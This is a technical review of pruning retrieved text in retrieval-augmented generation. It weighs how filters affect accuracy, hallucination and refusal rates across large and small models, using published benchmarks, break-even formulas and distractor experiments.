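# Removing retrieved text before a language model answers: effects on accuracy, hallucination and small models

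## What is removed, where, and how the result is measured

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, a large set of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The weights don't include yesterday's news or a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by finding text relevant to a question and giving the model both the text and the question to answer from. Some of the retrieved text is useless, and some of it leads the model into mistakes it would not otherwise make. Many designers therefore add a step called pruning, which deletes part of the text before the model reads it. But pruning may delete the passage that contains the answer, and a small model has less knowledge of its own to fall back on, so the same cut might help a large model and hurt a small one.

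Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a search component together with an answering model, which reads the passages and writes the answer. The answering model had 400 million parameters (the numbers in its weights, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the system gave the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieved text in their comparison had 11 billion parameters and reached 36.6%. Retrieval let a small model beat one more than 25 times its size, which is a good reason to worry about removing the retrieved text.

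That first system also had some protection against bad passages. It ran the answering model on each passage separately and weighted each result by how well the passage matched the question, so a poor match had little effect on the answer. Most systems now paste all the passages into a single prompt, which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as the default. A single prompt has no such weights to limit the effect of a bad passage.

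### One question from search to answer

*Multi-Source Knowledge Pruning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its pruning system, PruningRAG, with the question "How much did Funko open at today?", which asks for the first price of the toy company's shares that day. The paper uses data from *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,409 questions that come with up to 50 web pages each and with simulated data services. Each question comes with the time it was asked, and for fast-changing facts Yang and colleagues saved the pages and data at that same time, so the right answer stays the same.

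To search the web pages, Yu and colleagues first cut them into passages of 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When there are fifty pages to search, their system narrows down the passages with BM25, a method that takes little compute and scores text by the words it shares with the question. A dense retriever then turns the question and each remaining passage into vectors and compares them, so it can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the question. The system keeps the top three passages. Separately, it picks the company's name out of the question, sends it to a financial data service and turns the reply into ordinary sentences.

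For Funko, the web page is about trading strategies and futures contracts, and presumably came up because it uses stock-market vocabulary. The data service returns an opening price of $7.16 and a latest price of $7.13.

Many systems now add reranking, in which a slower, more thorough model scores each candidate against the question and puts the best first. Reranking by itself deletes nothing. Even if the Funko price moved to the top of the list, the futures page would still be in the prompt below it. Reranking becomes pruning when the system keeps only the first few candidates or drops those below some score.

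The pruning step removes the web page and keeps the reply from the data service. The remaining text goes into a prompt with the question and instructions to reason step by step, keep the answer short, and reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know. The model correctly answers $7.16.

The pruning in this example still left the latest price, $7.13, in the prompt. Giving that price instead of the opening price is surely an easier mistake to make than quoting something from an essay on futures, and the answering model had to avoid it without help from the pruning.

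In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues point out that the stages stay the same and only control over them moves from the designer to the model.

### Four places to cut

A designer can cut the stored corpus, which is everything the system can search. This happens before anyone asks a question, and it affects every later question. Deleting all pages on futures would remove irrelevant text from the Funko prompt, but it would ruin the answer for the next person who asks about futures. Tang and colleagues make the same complaint about offline decisions in general, because the system cannot yet learn whether the decision was right.

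A system can also drop a whole knowledge source for one question, as in the Funko example, where it dropped the web pages and kept the data service. This is quick because one decision covers everything in the source, but that also makes a wrong decision more harmful. At the extreme, the system drops every source and the model answers closed-book, with no retrieved text.

Filtering by passage is finer, because the filter judges each passage separately and can keep one part of a web page while discarding the next. Filtering by sentence is finer still. If the futures page had mentioned Funko's opening price in one line, only a sentence-level filter could have kept that line and removed the rest. It could also have removed the $7.13. But a sentence can depend on another for its meaning. "It opened at $7.16" is of little use if the filter has deleted the sentence that says what "it" was.

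Some text is removed unintentionally because it doesn't fit within a length limit. Yang and colleagues gave their models at most 4,000 tokens of web text, and for more than 30% of the questions, the answer was in the search results but did not fit. Papers also disagree about where retrieval ends and pruning begins. Yu and colleagues count BM25 and the dense retriever as "fine-grained pruning", though most people would call them retrieval.

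This report covers pruning, which deletes parts of the retrieved text and leaves the remaining words unchanged. It excludes summarising and compression into vectors. When a model summarises, it rewrites the text and may introduce an error that was in none of the sources. RECOMP, which Tang and colleagues list alongside the pruning methods, produces summaries of this kind. xRAG compresses text into vectors, reducing a whole passage to the space of one token. If answers then get worse, it is hard to tell whether the information was missing or the model failed to read the vector.

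### What a filter can get wrong

A filter can err by keeping distractors or by discarding text that the model needs. A distractor is a passage that does not support the right answer and makes the model less likely to give it. A stricter filter tends to remove more distractors but also more of the text that the model needs.

Yang and colleagues estimated that, in the CRAG data, the first five web pages contain the answer for about 69% of questions, and the full set of fifty contains it for 85%. A rule that keeps only the first five therefore removes every copy of the answer for about 16% of questions. It also removes 45 pages of possible distractors, so it may still be worth using.

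A good answering model may ignore a distractor that gets through the filter, but if the filter deletes the only passage with the answer, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its own weights. When Lewis and colleagues gave their answering model the words "The Sun" without any retrieved text, it completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, so the title must have been in the weights. On Natural Questions, their full system also answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

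Researchers measure a model's parametric knowledge by first asking it the questions closed-book, without any retrieved text. The questions it answers correctly are labeled known, and the rest unknown. The labels depend on the model as well as the question. Today's opening price of Funko is unknown to every model because the price did not exist when they were trained, but most large models know who wrote *The Sun Also Rises*, and a very small one perhaps does not. If a filter wrongly deletes a passage naming Hemingway as the author, the large model can still answer, but the small one may not be able to.

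The split is somewhat rough, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Similarly, a model that answers correctly when given the right passage may have already known the answer. Tang and colleagues therefore credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model fails without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Yang and colleagues sort each answer into one of three groups. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the missing rate is the share it declines to answer, usually with "I don't know". The score is accuracy minus the hallucination rate, so a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1, and a missing one as 0.

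Because of that third group, a filter can lower the hallucination rate without helping the model to answer anything. Here is an invented example with 100 questions and three filters:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Filter A | 40 | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Filter B | 52 | 18 | 30 | 34 |
| Filter C | 34 | 18 | 48 | 16 |

All three filters cut hallucination from 30% to 18%. Filter B turned wrong answers into correct ones, while filter A only made the model say "I don't know" twelve more times. With filter C, the model's score rose even though it gave six fewer correct answers.

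Real models differ in this way too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. One had 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% unanswered; the other had 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% unanswered. Nearly all of the difference in errors comes from willingness to guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both right 38.8% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 58.7%.

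For a share price, "I don't know" is still a much better answer than a made-up number. How much better depends on the use, but the score sets the difference arbitrarily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, work out when such a score rewards answering. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", a model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), so with a penalty of 3 the model needs to be more than 75% confident. Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so a model scores best by always guessing.

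The term "hallucination rate" has more than one definition. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book benchmark from 2026, uses the same kind of score but divides wrong answers by all answers that were not correct, instead of by all questions. By that definition, the invented system starts at 50%, and the filters bring it to 30% (A), 37.5% (B) and 27% (C). This makes the best filter (B) look like the worst of the three and the worst (C) look like the best.

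Many studies of pruning use older measures that compare strings of text. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference after minor clean-up, such as removing punctuation. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "$7.16" and the model writes "It opened at $7.16", exact match gives 0. Token F1 gives 0.4, because one of the answer's four words is in the reference (a precision of 1/4) and the whole reference is in the answer (a recall of 1). Both measures count "I don't know" as wrong, so a study that reports only these scores cannot show whether a filter led the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer.

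### Large and small models

The crudest possible filter deletes everything, and Yang and colleagues happen to have the numbers for it. They ran the same 1,335 questions with up to five web pages in the prompt and with none. Reading their results in the direction of removal gives this, in percent (the score in points):

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
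| Llama 2 7B | 16.4 → 14.8 | 83.1 → 78.4 | 0.5 → 6.7 | −66.7 → −63.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.3 → 22.3 | 61.0 → 28.7 | 9.7 → 49.0 | −31.7 → −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.5 → 23.7 | 45.6 → 33.8 | 25.9 → 42.6 | −17.1 → −10.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.6 → 32.3 | 31.1 → 28.9 | 33.3 → 38.8 | 4.5 → 3.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.9 → 33.5 | 28.2 → 13.5 | 35.9 → 53.0 | 7.7 → 20.0 |

Every model lost some accuracy and hallucinated less, mostly because it declined to answer more often. The loss in accuracy did not clearly depend on model size. In the Llama 2 family, the large model lost far more accuracy than the small one (7.0 points against 1.6). In the Llama 3 family, the small model lost more (4.8 points against 3.3), but a 1.5-point gap on this many questions could easily be noise. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and deleting all the retrieved text is a poor stand-in for a filter that tries to delete only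 the bad parts.

Two findings point to different conclusions about how much small models lose when a filter removes useful text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that retrieved text significantly improved the accuracy of smaller models, which suggests that a careless filter would hurt them most. Yu and colleagues suspected the same when pruning lowered the accuracy of their one-billion-parameter model and raised that of the larger ones. But *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models an oracle passage, one chosen because it contains the answer, for questions they could not answer closed-book, and a model with 7 billion parameters still got only 14.6% of them right. If a small model mostly fails to use the right passage, removing that passage does little to lower its accuracy.

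## Formal arguments: when removing a passage should help

Someone who updates their beliefs correctly can expect to do at least as well with an extra piece of free information as without it, so an ideal reasoner would not expect pruning to improve an answer. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with proofs of this result and extends Good's proof to uncertain evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in an article from 1931. If deleting a passage raises a language model's accuracy, the model must therefore have been using that passage badly, and how badly will vary from model to model.

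### The break-even rule

Take a set of questions with one retrieved passage each, and ask a model every question twice, with the passage and without it. Let *g* be the chance that the passage turns a wrong answer right, and *h* the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. On all other questions the passage makes no difference to whether the answer is right, so:

accuracy with the passage = accuracy without it + *g* − *h*

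Removing the passage therefore raises accuracy whenever *h* is greater than *g*.

Both chances depend on what the model already knows, because a passage can help only with questions the model can't already answer and harm only those it can. Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the answers, and the passage leads it to the right answer on a share *a* of the questions it doesn't know and to a wrong answer on a share *b* of those it does. Then *g* = (1 − *k*)*a* and *h* = *kb*, so removing the passage improves accuracy when *k* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* uses the same weighted sum, *g* − *h*, which was negative for ordinary retrieval with every model in its main test.

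*A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) makes a similar subtraction for each token of the answer. It treats the model's next-token prediction as a blend of the model's own knowledge and the retrieved text, and splits the text's effect into a benefit (what it adds) and a detriment (where it misleads the model).

So far, "I don't know" has counted as wrong. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores zero, the score is accuracy minus *L* times the hallucination rate. If removal lowers accuracy by *x* points and the hallucination rate by *y* points, it raises the score when *L* is greater than *x*/*y*. A passage that only ever turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer has *g* = *h* = 0, so removing it leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the score for any positive *L*.

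In Yang and colleagues' results, whether deleting all retrieved text helped depended on the penalty *L*. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell by 7.0 points and its hallucination rate by 32.3, so deletion helped at any *L* above 0.22. For Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell by 3.3 points and hallucination by 2.2, so *L* had to exceed 1.5. OpenAI suggests a penalty of 9 for tests that demand 90% confidence, and at that level deleting everything would have been the right choice for all five models.

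### The same passage for a large and a small model

The three invented models below each get the same 100 questions and passages. The last row is for a filter that discards 15% of the helpful passages and keeps 30% of the harmful ones.

| | Large model | Small model that reads as well | Small model that reads poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known closed-book | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Rescued by the passage | 8 of 40 | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
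| Spoiled by the passage | 12 of 60 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Change in right answers if all passages go | +4 | −12 | +6 |
| Change with the filter | +7.2 | +0.4 | +6.4 |

The first two models use text equally well: a passage has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 20% chance of spoiling a right one. They differ only in how often they answer correctly without the passage, yet removal helps the large model and hurts the small one. This is the simplest argument for suspecting that removal hurts small models, but it assumes that a small model uses a passage as well as a large one. The third model, which is also small, uses passages less well and gains even more from removal than the large model does. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of the two small models is more realistic.

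*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a passage's usefulness as a model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without any. (Some filters instead estimate an "information gain" from the probabilities that the answering model assigns.) Each of the four models tested, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, did best with the passages that were useful to itself. Passages picked for another model worked less well than passages picked by people. Some of this follows from the definition. If Llama can already answer a question, no passage counts as useful to it, so a Qwen model given only Llama's useful passages gets none for that question, even if it can't answer without help. A filter tuned to one model could remove passages that another model needs in the same way.

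### When an imperfect filter stops paying

Let *d* be the share of helpful passages that a filter discards and *c* the share of harmful passages that it keeps. The filter prevents *h*(1 − *c*) of the spoiled answers and forfeits *gd* of the rescues. Compared with no filtering, accuracy changes by

*h*(1 − *c*) − *gd*

and filtering pays as long as *d* is below (*h*/*g*)(1 − *c*).

For the small model that reads well, with *c* at 30%, that limit is 17.5%. The filter in the table discards 15%, just under the limit. The large model has no such limit, since it would still do better with the filter even if every helpful passage were discarded. Penalizing wrong answers raises the limit if the model says "I don't know" whenever it lacks evidence. Wrongly discarding a passage then lowers the score by one point, while a distractor that turns a right answer wrong lowers it by 1 + *L*. With *L* = 1,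 the small model's limit doubles to 35%.

Most filters score each passage and drop those below a cut-off. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (Song, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a single cut-off makes sense. It assumes that the higher a passage's similarity score, the more likely that score is for relevant text relative to noise. There is then at most one crossing point, where a score is equally likely for both, and lower scores are more typical of noise. The best cut-off may be elsewhere. If only 2% of retrieved passages are relevant, a passage at the crossing point still has only a 2% chance of being relevant. Whether to keep it depends on how much a relevant passage helps the model and how much noise hurts it, which similarity scores don't measure.

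### Passages that are useful only together

The rule so far treats each passage on its own, which fails when a question takes two steps. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, gives an example: which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* hold? One passage, about the film, identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and another, about Temple, gives the position. If the model knows neither fact, neither passage helps unless the model also has the other. A filter that tests passages one at a time would score both at zero and could delete both.

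Removing one passage at a time from the full set would fix this case, because removing either passage ruins the answer. But this method fails when two passages both state the answer, because removing either one changes nothing, so both look worthless.

Kumar tested a common type of filter, which estimates whether a passage implies a statement built from the question. On single-step questions, the filter scored a needed passage above a distractor about 93% of the time. On the two-step questions of HotpotQA, a standard dataset, it did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The passage on Temple is especially hard to recognise because the question does not name her. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing the answers, this filter reduced exact match on HotpotQA from 47.0% to 33.6%.

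The filter did more damage in larger models. Compared with the best practical alternative, it lowered exact match by 4.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 14.2 at 1.5 billion and 19.4 at 3 billion. This runs against the idea that losing text hurts small models most, though all three models are small and the smallest had little accuracy to lose. It answered only 10.8% of the questions even with both needed passages in the prompt. The trend also partly reversed on MuSiQue, another multi-step dataset, where the loss fell from 11.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.1 at 3 billion.

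Even a good filter is more likely to drop a needed passage when a question requires several. If it keeps each needed passage 90% of the time, independently, it keeps both of two 81% of the time and all of four only 66% of the time. The search may also have missed one of them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a search for ten passages missed at least one needed fact for more than 90% of one type of multi-step question. If the film passage is missing and the model can't make the link itself, deleting the passage about Temple does no harm.

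One remedy is to score whole sets, but twenty passages can form more than a million sets. Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, train a scorer on correct sets and on copies spoiled by adding, removing or replacing passages. Kumar instead checks each passage against the step it belongs to, here "Which position did Shirley Temple hold?". This raised the chance that the right passage outscores another from 55% to 84% with the sub-questions supplied by MuSiQue, and to 64% with sub-questions from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Kumar did not test whether the answers improved.

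### Filters with a guaranteed recall rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a filter's cut-off so that the filter keeps a chosen share of the relevant text. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply it to short snippets before the model answers. Suppose they have 99 snippets already labeled relevant and want to keep 90% of such text. They rank the 99 by score, best first, and set the cut-off at the 90th snippet's score. If a new relevant snippet comes from the same population, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of passing.

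This sets an upper limit on *d* but not on *c*, so a filter that deletes nothing meets the guarantee. The limit also applies to snippets labeled relevant, which may not be the ones that help a particular model. Chakraborty and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B both to label the snippets and to write the answers. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the filter may keep all the relevant text for easy questions and lose half of it for hard ones.

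Their filters hit their targets, but the gains were modest and came from one large model. On the NeuCLIR collection, the filter based on text similarity removed 22% of the text at a 95% target and raised the answer score, a form of F1 based on facts chosen by people, from 0.69 to 0.72. At an 80% target it removed 53% of the text, and the score of 0.68 was statistically indistinguishable from the score without filtering.

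Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, tested a conformal filter on 13 datasets with an 8-billion-parameter model and got much more mixed results. Answer consistency, as judged by another model, rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on one set of expert questions. It fell on two financial datasets, from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%. The search on those two often returned no correct passage in the top ten, which made the calibration sample unrepresentative and violated the assumption behind the guarantee.

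The method gives a 90% chance that a correct passage is kept, but Geissler and colleagues also state this guarantee backwards, as a 90% chance that a kept passage is correct. If 10% of passages are correct and the filter keeps 90% of them and half of the rest, only 17% of the passages it keeps are correct.

For multi-step questions, it also matters whether the guarantee covers one relevant passage or all of them. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, select evidence for and against factual claims. When they set a 90% target for keeping at least one supporting passage, their method kept every supporting passage for only 45.7% of claims. Calibrating for every supporting passage raised this to 91.6%, but increased the average selection from 3.3 passages to 8.3. When they calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the rate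 of keeping at least one supporting passage fell as low as 77.9%.

Even perfect recall wouldn't guarantee a good answer. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), an oracle selection covered far more of the needed content than the paper's own method, yet the answers written from it were no more complete. Some conformal methods do make guarantees about answers. *BalanceRAG* (2026), for example, limits the error rate among the questions a system answers. A system can meet such a limit by answering fewer questions, so meeting the limit doesn't show that removing a passage improved anything.

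### EntroPrefill and the stability of the first token

*EntroPrefill* (Inbasekaran, 2026) offers a guarantee about the model's output when passages are removed partway through its computation. A language model processes the prompt in a stack of layers, and in each layer every token takes in information from earlier tokens according to attention weights that add up to 1. EntroPrefill runs the first layers on the full prompt and measures how much attention the question's tokens give to each passage. It then removes the passages that received little attention, within preset limits, before running the remaining layers.

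Suppose the dropped passages had a share *η* of a token's attention, and no token contributes a vector longer than *V*. The original output was (1 − *η*) × (kept part) + *η* × (dropped part), and the new output is just the kept part. The output therefore changes by *η* times the difference between the two parts, or at most 2*Vη*. The theorem limits the change in any candidate token's final score to *D*, found by adding up these errors over the later layers and allowing for how much each layer could amplify them. If the top candidate for the first token of the answer leads by more than 2*D*, it stays on top, because it can lose at most *D* and a rival can gain at most *D*.

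However, *η* has to hold for every kept token in every later layer of the unpruned run, which is the run that pruning is meant to avoid. Inbasekaran proves that attention in the early layers is no substitute, because a later layer may rely on a token that the early layers almost ignored. The passage on Shirley Temple could easily be such a case, since it matters only once the model has connected the film to the actress. The amplification factors can also make *D* too large to be useful. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often the condition holds at a useful level of pruning.

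When the condition holds, the theorem covers only the first token. The answers "$7.16" and "$7.13" for Funko's opening price could share a first token, the dollar sign, and still differ. The theorem also guarantees only that the output stays the same, whether right or wrong. If a distractor led the model to a wrong one-token answer, a cut that meets the condition preserves that answer. For one-token answers, such a cut makes *g* and *h* both zero, so it may save computation but cannot raise accuracy.

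## Controlled experiments: adding irrelevant or misleading text on purpose

The break-even rule depends on *h*, the chance that a passage turns a right answer wrong. Researchers can measure this directly by adding text they know is useless or misleading and comparing a model's answers with and without it. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time solved far fewer of them. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information reduced the harm. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used artificial problems in which the researchers controlled every step of the solution. The irrelevant text led models to choose wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes.

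### Random passages

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding passages drawn at random from Wikipedia sometimes raised accuracy, by up to about 35%. If that held in general, deleting unrelated text would be a mistake.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the reported accuracy gain from adding random passages, then traced it largely to the way the test was set up. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the passages did not contain the answer, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. With only the right passage in the prompt, models often started a longer sentence and were cut off, or wrote NO-RES anyway. These failures became rarer as random passages were added. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 68.7% with twelve random passages, but the starting figure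 was low because 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as rows of underscores.

Mazuryk and colleagues then dropped the five-token rule and the NO-RES option, used each model's normal chat format and allowed 100 tokens. Adding fourteen random passages now lowered accuracy in all five models, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. (With a differently worded prompt, Qwen 2.5 still gained 2.2 points from the random passages.) Removing random text therefore seems to improve accuracy only slightly.

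Search engines, though, return passages that resemble the question rather than random text. In the original setup, adding one such passage that didn't contain the answer cut the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 56.5% to 42.8%. The tests with the better prompt covered only random passages, so some of that 13.7-point loss may also be due to the old prompt.

### The distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured the harm of look-alike passages more carefully. They give a model a question and one passage that does not answer it, and ask the model to answer from the passage or else to write "NO-RESPONSE". The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

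distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and takes little compute, because the model only has to process the prompt without writing an answer. But a model may ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, which also counts as failing to decline. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would raise the scores of all passages for the same question about equally, so the ranking among them still holds.

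To find bad passages, they first excluded any passage that contained the reference answer or implied it according to a separate model. They then collected candidates in several ways:

- They took the top remaining result of an ordinary dense retriever, with and without a reranker.
- They skewed the retriever away from the answer, by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's vector before searching. This looks for text that is about the question but not about its answer.
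- They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of misleading passage: one on a related topic, one about a hypothetical situation, one that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, and one that offers a wrong answer with a "may have been".

For Llama 3.1 8B, the reranked search results were the most distracting on average, and the generated passages on related topics were the least. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results distracted the model more than those further down, and reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting. An irrelevant passage ranks high only if it looks relevant, so it may well mislead the answering model too. This is a problem for the simplest kind of pruning, which keeps only the first few results and so mostly removes the distractors that would have done the least harm.

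Amiraz and colleagues then tested how distractors affect accuracy when the right passage is also in the prompt. They called a passage hard if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and weak if below 0.2. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Right passage alone | Plus a weak distractor | Plus a hard distractor | Points lost to the hard one |
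|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |

With the right passage alone, the smallest models did about as well as the largest. When a hard distractor was added, all three 3-billion-parameter models lost more than 11 points, nearly twice as much as the 70-billion-parameter one. So small models gain the most when a filter removes a hard distractor and keeps the answer, contrary to the suspicion that pruning hurts them. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because the 0.8 cut-off for "hard" compares passages across questions, so a harmless passage could have passed as hard if the model already knew the answer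 to its question.

In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor includes the statement that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon 3 3B answered with that film. The distractor had a distracting effect of at least 0.97 for the three smallest models, between 0.31 and 0.44 for the middle three, and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

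Amiraz and colleagues argue that how distracting a passage is depends mainly on the passage, not the model. Rank correlations of this effect between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. That is enough for a filter tuned on one model to be of some use to another, but at 0.47, many passages still distract one model and not the other.

Training can also make a model more resistant to distracting text, so that it needs less pruning. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues trained models on mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. Amiraz and colleagues later did so with 800 questions and their hardest distractors. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions not used in their training, Llama 3.1 8B originally answered correctly 39.8% of the time when none of the passages contained the answer. This rose to 56.8% after training on ordinary search results and to 68.9% after training on hard distractors, so the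 knowledge was evidently already in the model's weights. On Natural Questions, when the right passage was present, the model was slightly less accurate after the hard training (59.8%) than after the ordinary training (62.4%).

### True statements about the wrong thing

The "misconception" passage is an odd text that few search engines would find. A more ordinary distractor is a true statement about a different year, place or person, such as yesterday's opening price for Funko. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares such statements with false ones. It has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "insufficient information" option and three short texts: one with the right answer, one with a true fact about something else, and one that falsely gives that other fact as the answer. The second and third texts therefore point to the same wrong option.

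They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book. The true but misplaced fact, on its own, led the models to the wrong option 29.3% of the time, and the false statement did so 75.4% of the time. (One model, OLMo 2 13B, accounts for much of the first figure. Without it the average is 20.6%.)

Adding the right text reduced the harm from misplaced facts to 0.9%. With false statements, 21.0% of the answers were still wrong in the expected way. That rate was 3.9% when the right text came first and 38.1% when the false text did. The texts came after the question in these prompts, so the first text was also the nearest to the question, and either its order or its closeness to the question might explain the difference.

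A misplaced fact therefore does little harm as long as the right passage reaches the model, but it becomes harmful if the search missed that passage or the filter deleted it. Misplaced facts are also hard to filter out. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a misplaced fact applied to the question, the models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, even though each text explicitly gave its year, place or subject. A filter built on that judgment would have kept more than a third of these distractors. It would also have kept nearly all the false statements, because those do address the question.

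### Length alone

Added text can also lower a model's accuracy without being misleading. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that fit in a short prompt and inserted filler between the information needed and the question. The four tasks were adding up three of fifty listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programs. To check that the model could still find the information, they separately asked it to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower.

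Essays might distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. In the strictest version, they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so the only difference from the short prompt was the greater distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama lost 50 points on the additions (from 97% to 47%), about 20 on mathematics, 21 on the exam questions and 50 on programming. Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 34 points. Du and colleagues connect this to training, which gives models more practice with some positions in a prompt than with others.

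The harm starts well before 30,000 tokens. At 3,750 tokens, the two models lost 1.7 to 11.3 points, depending on the task. The Funko prompt, with three passages of at most 200 tokens, is much too short for this to matter, but the 4,000 tokens of web text that Yang, Sun and colleagues allow in CRAG are long enough.

Stronger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition problems and at most 7 points on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on mathematics. The results for a Claude model are hard to use because two of the four rows in the table are identical. As with hard distractors, a shorter prompt could help the weaker models most.

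Du and colleagues' remedy in effect has the answering model prune its own input. The model copies out the relevant text, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only that copy. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the gain comes from the copying itself, which added 5.6 points even when there was no filler to remove. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two long-document tests. The method can still lose the answer, because the model, rather than a separate filter, may leave it out of the copy.

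### The instruction to use only the text

Some of the damage blamed on irrelevant text is really due to the prompt. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 different questions about well-known subjects, with 147 runs for each condition:

| | Right | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved text, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
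| True but off-topic text | 0% | 100% |

The model could answer most of these questions without help, but it answered none of them when given off-topic passages. It was following its instructions, not confused by the text. In both conditions with text, the prompt instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". The closed-book prompt instructed it to use its own knowledge.

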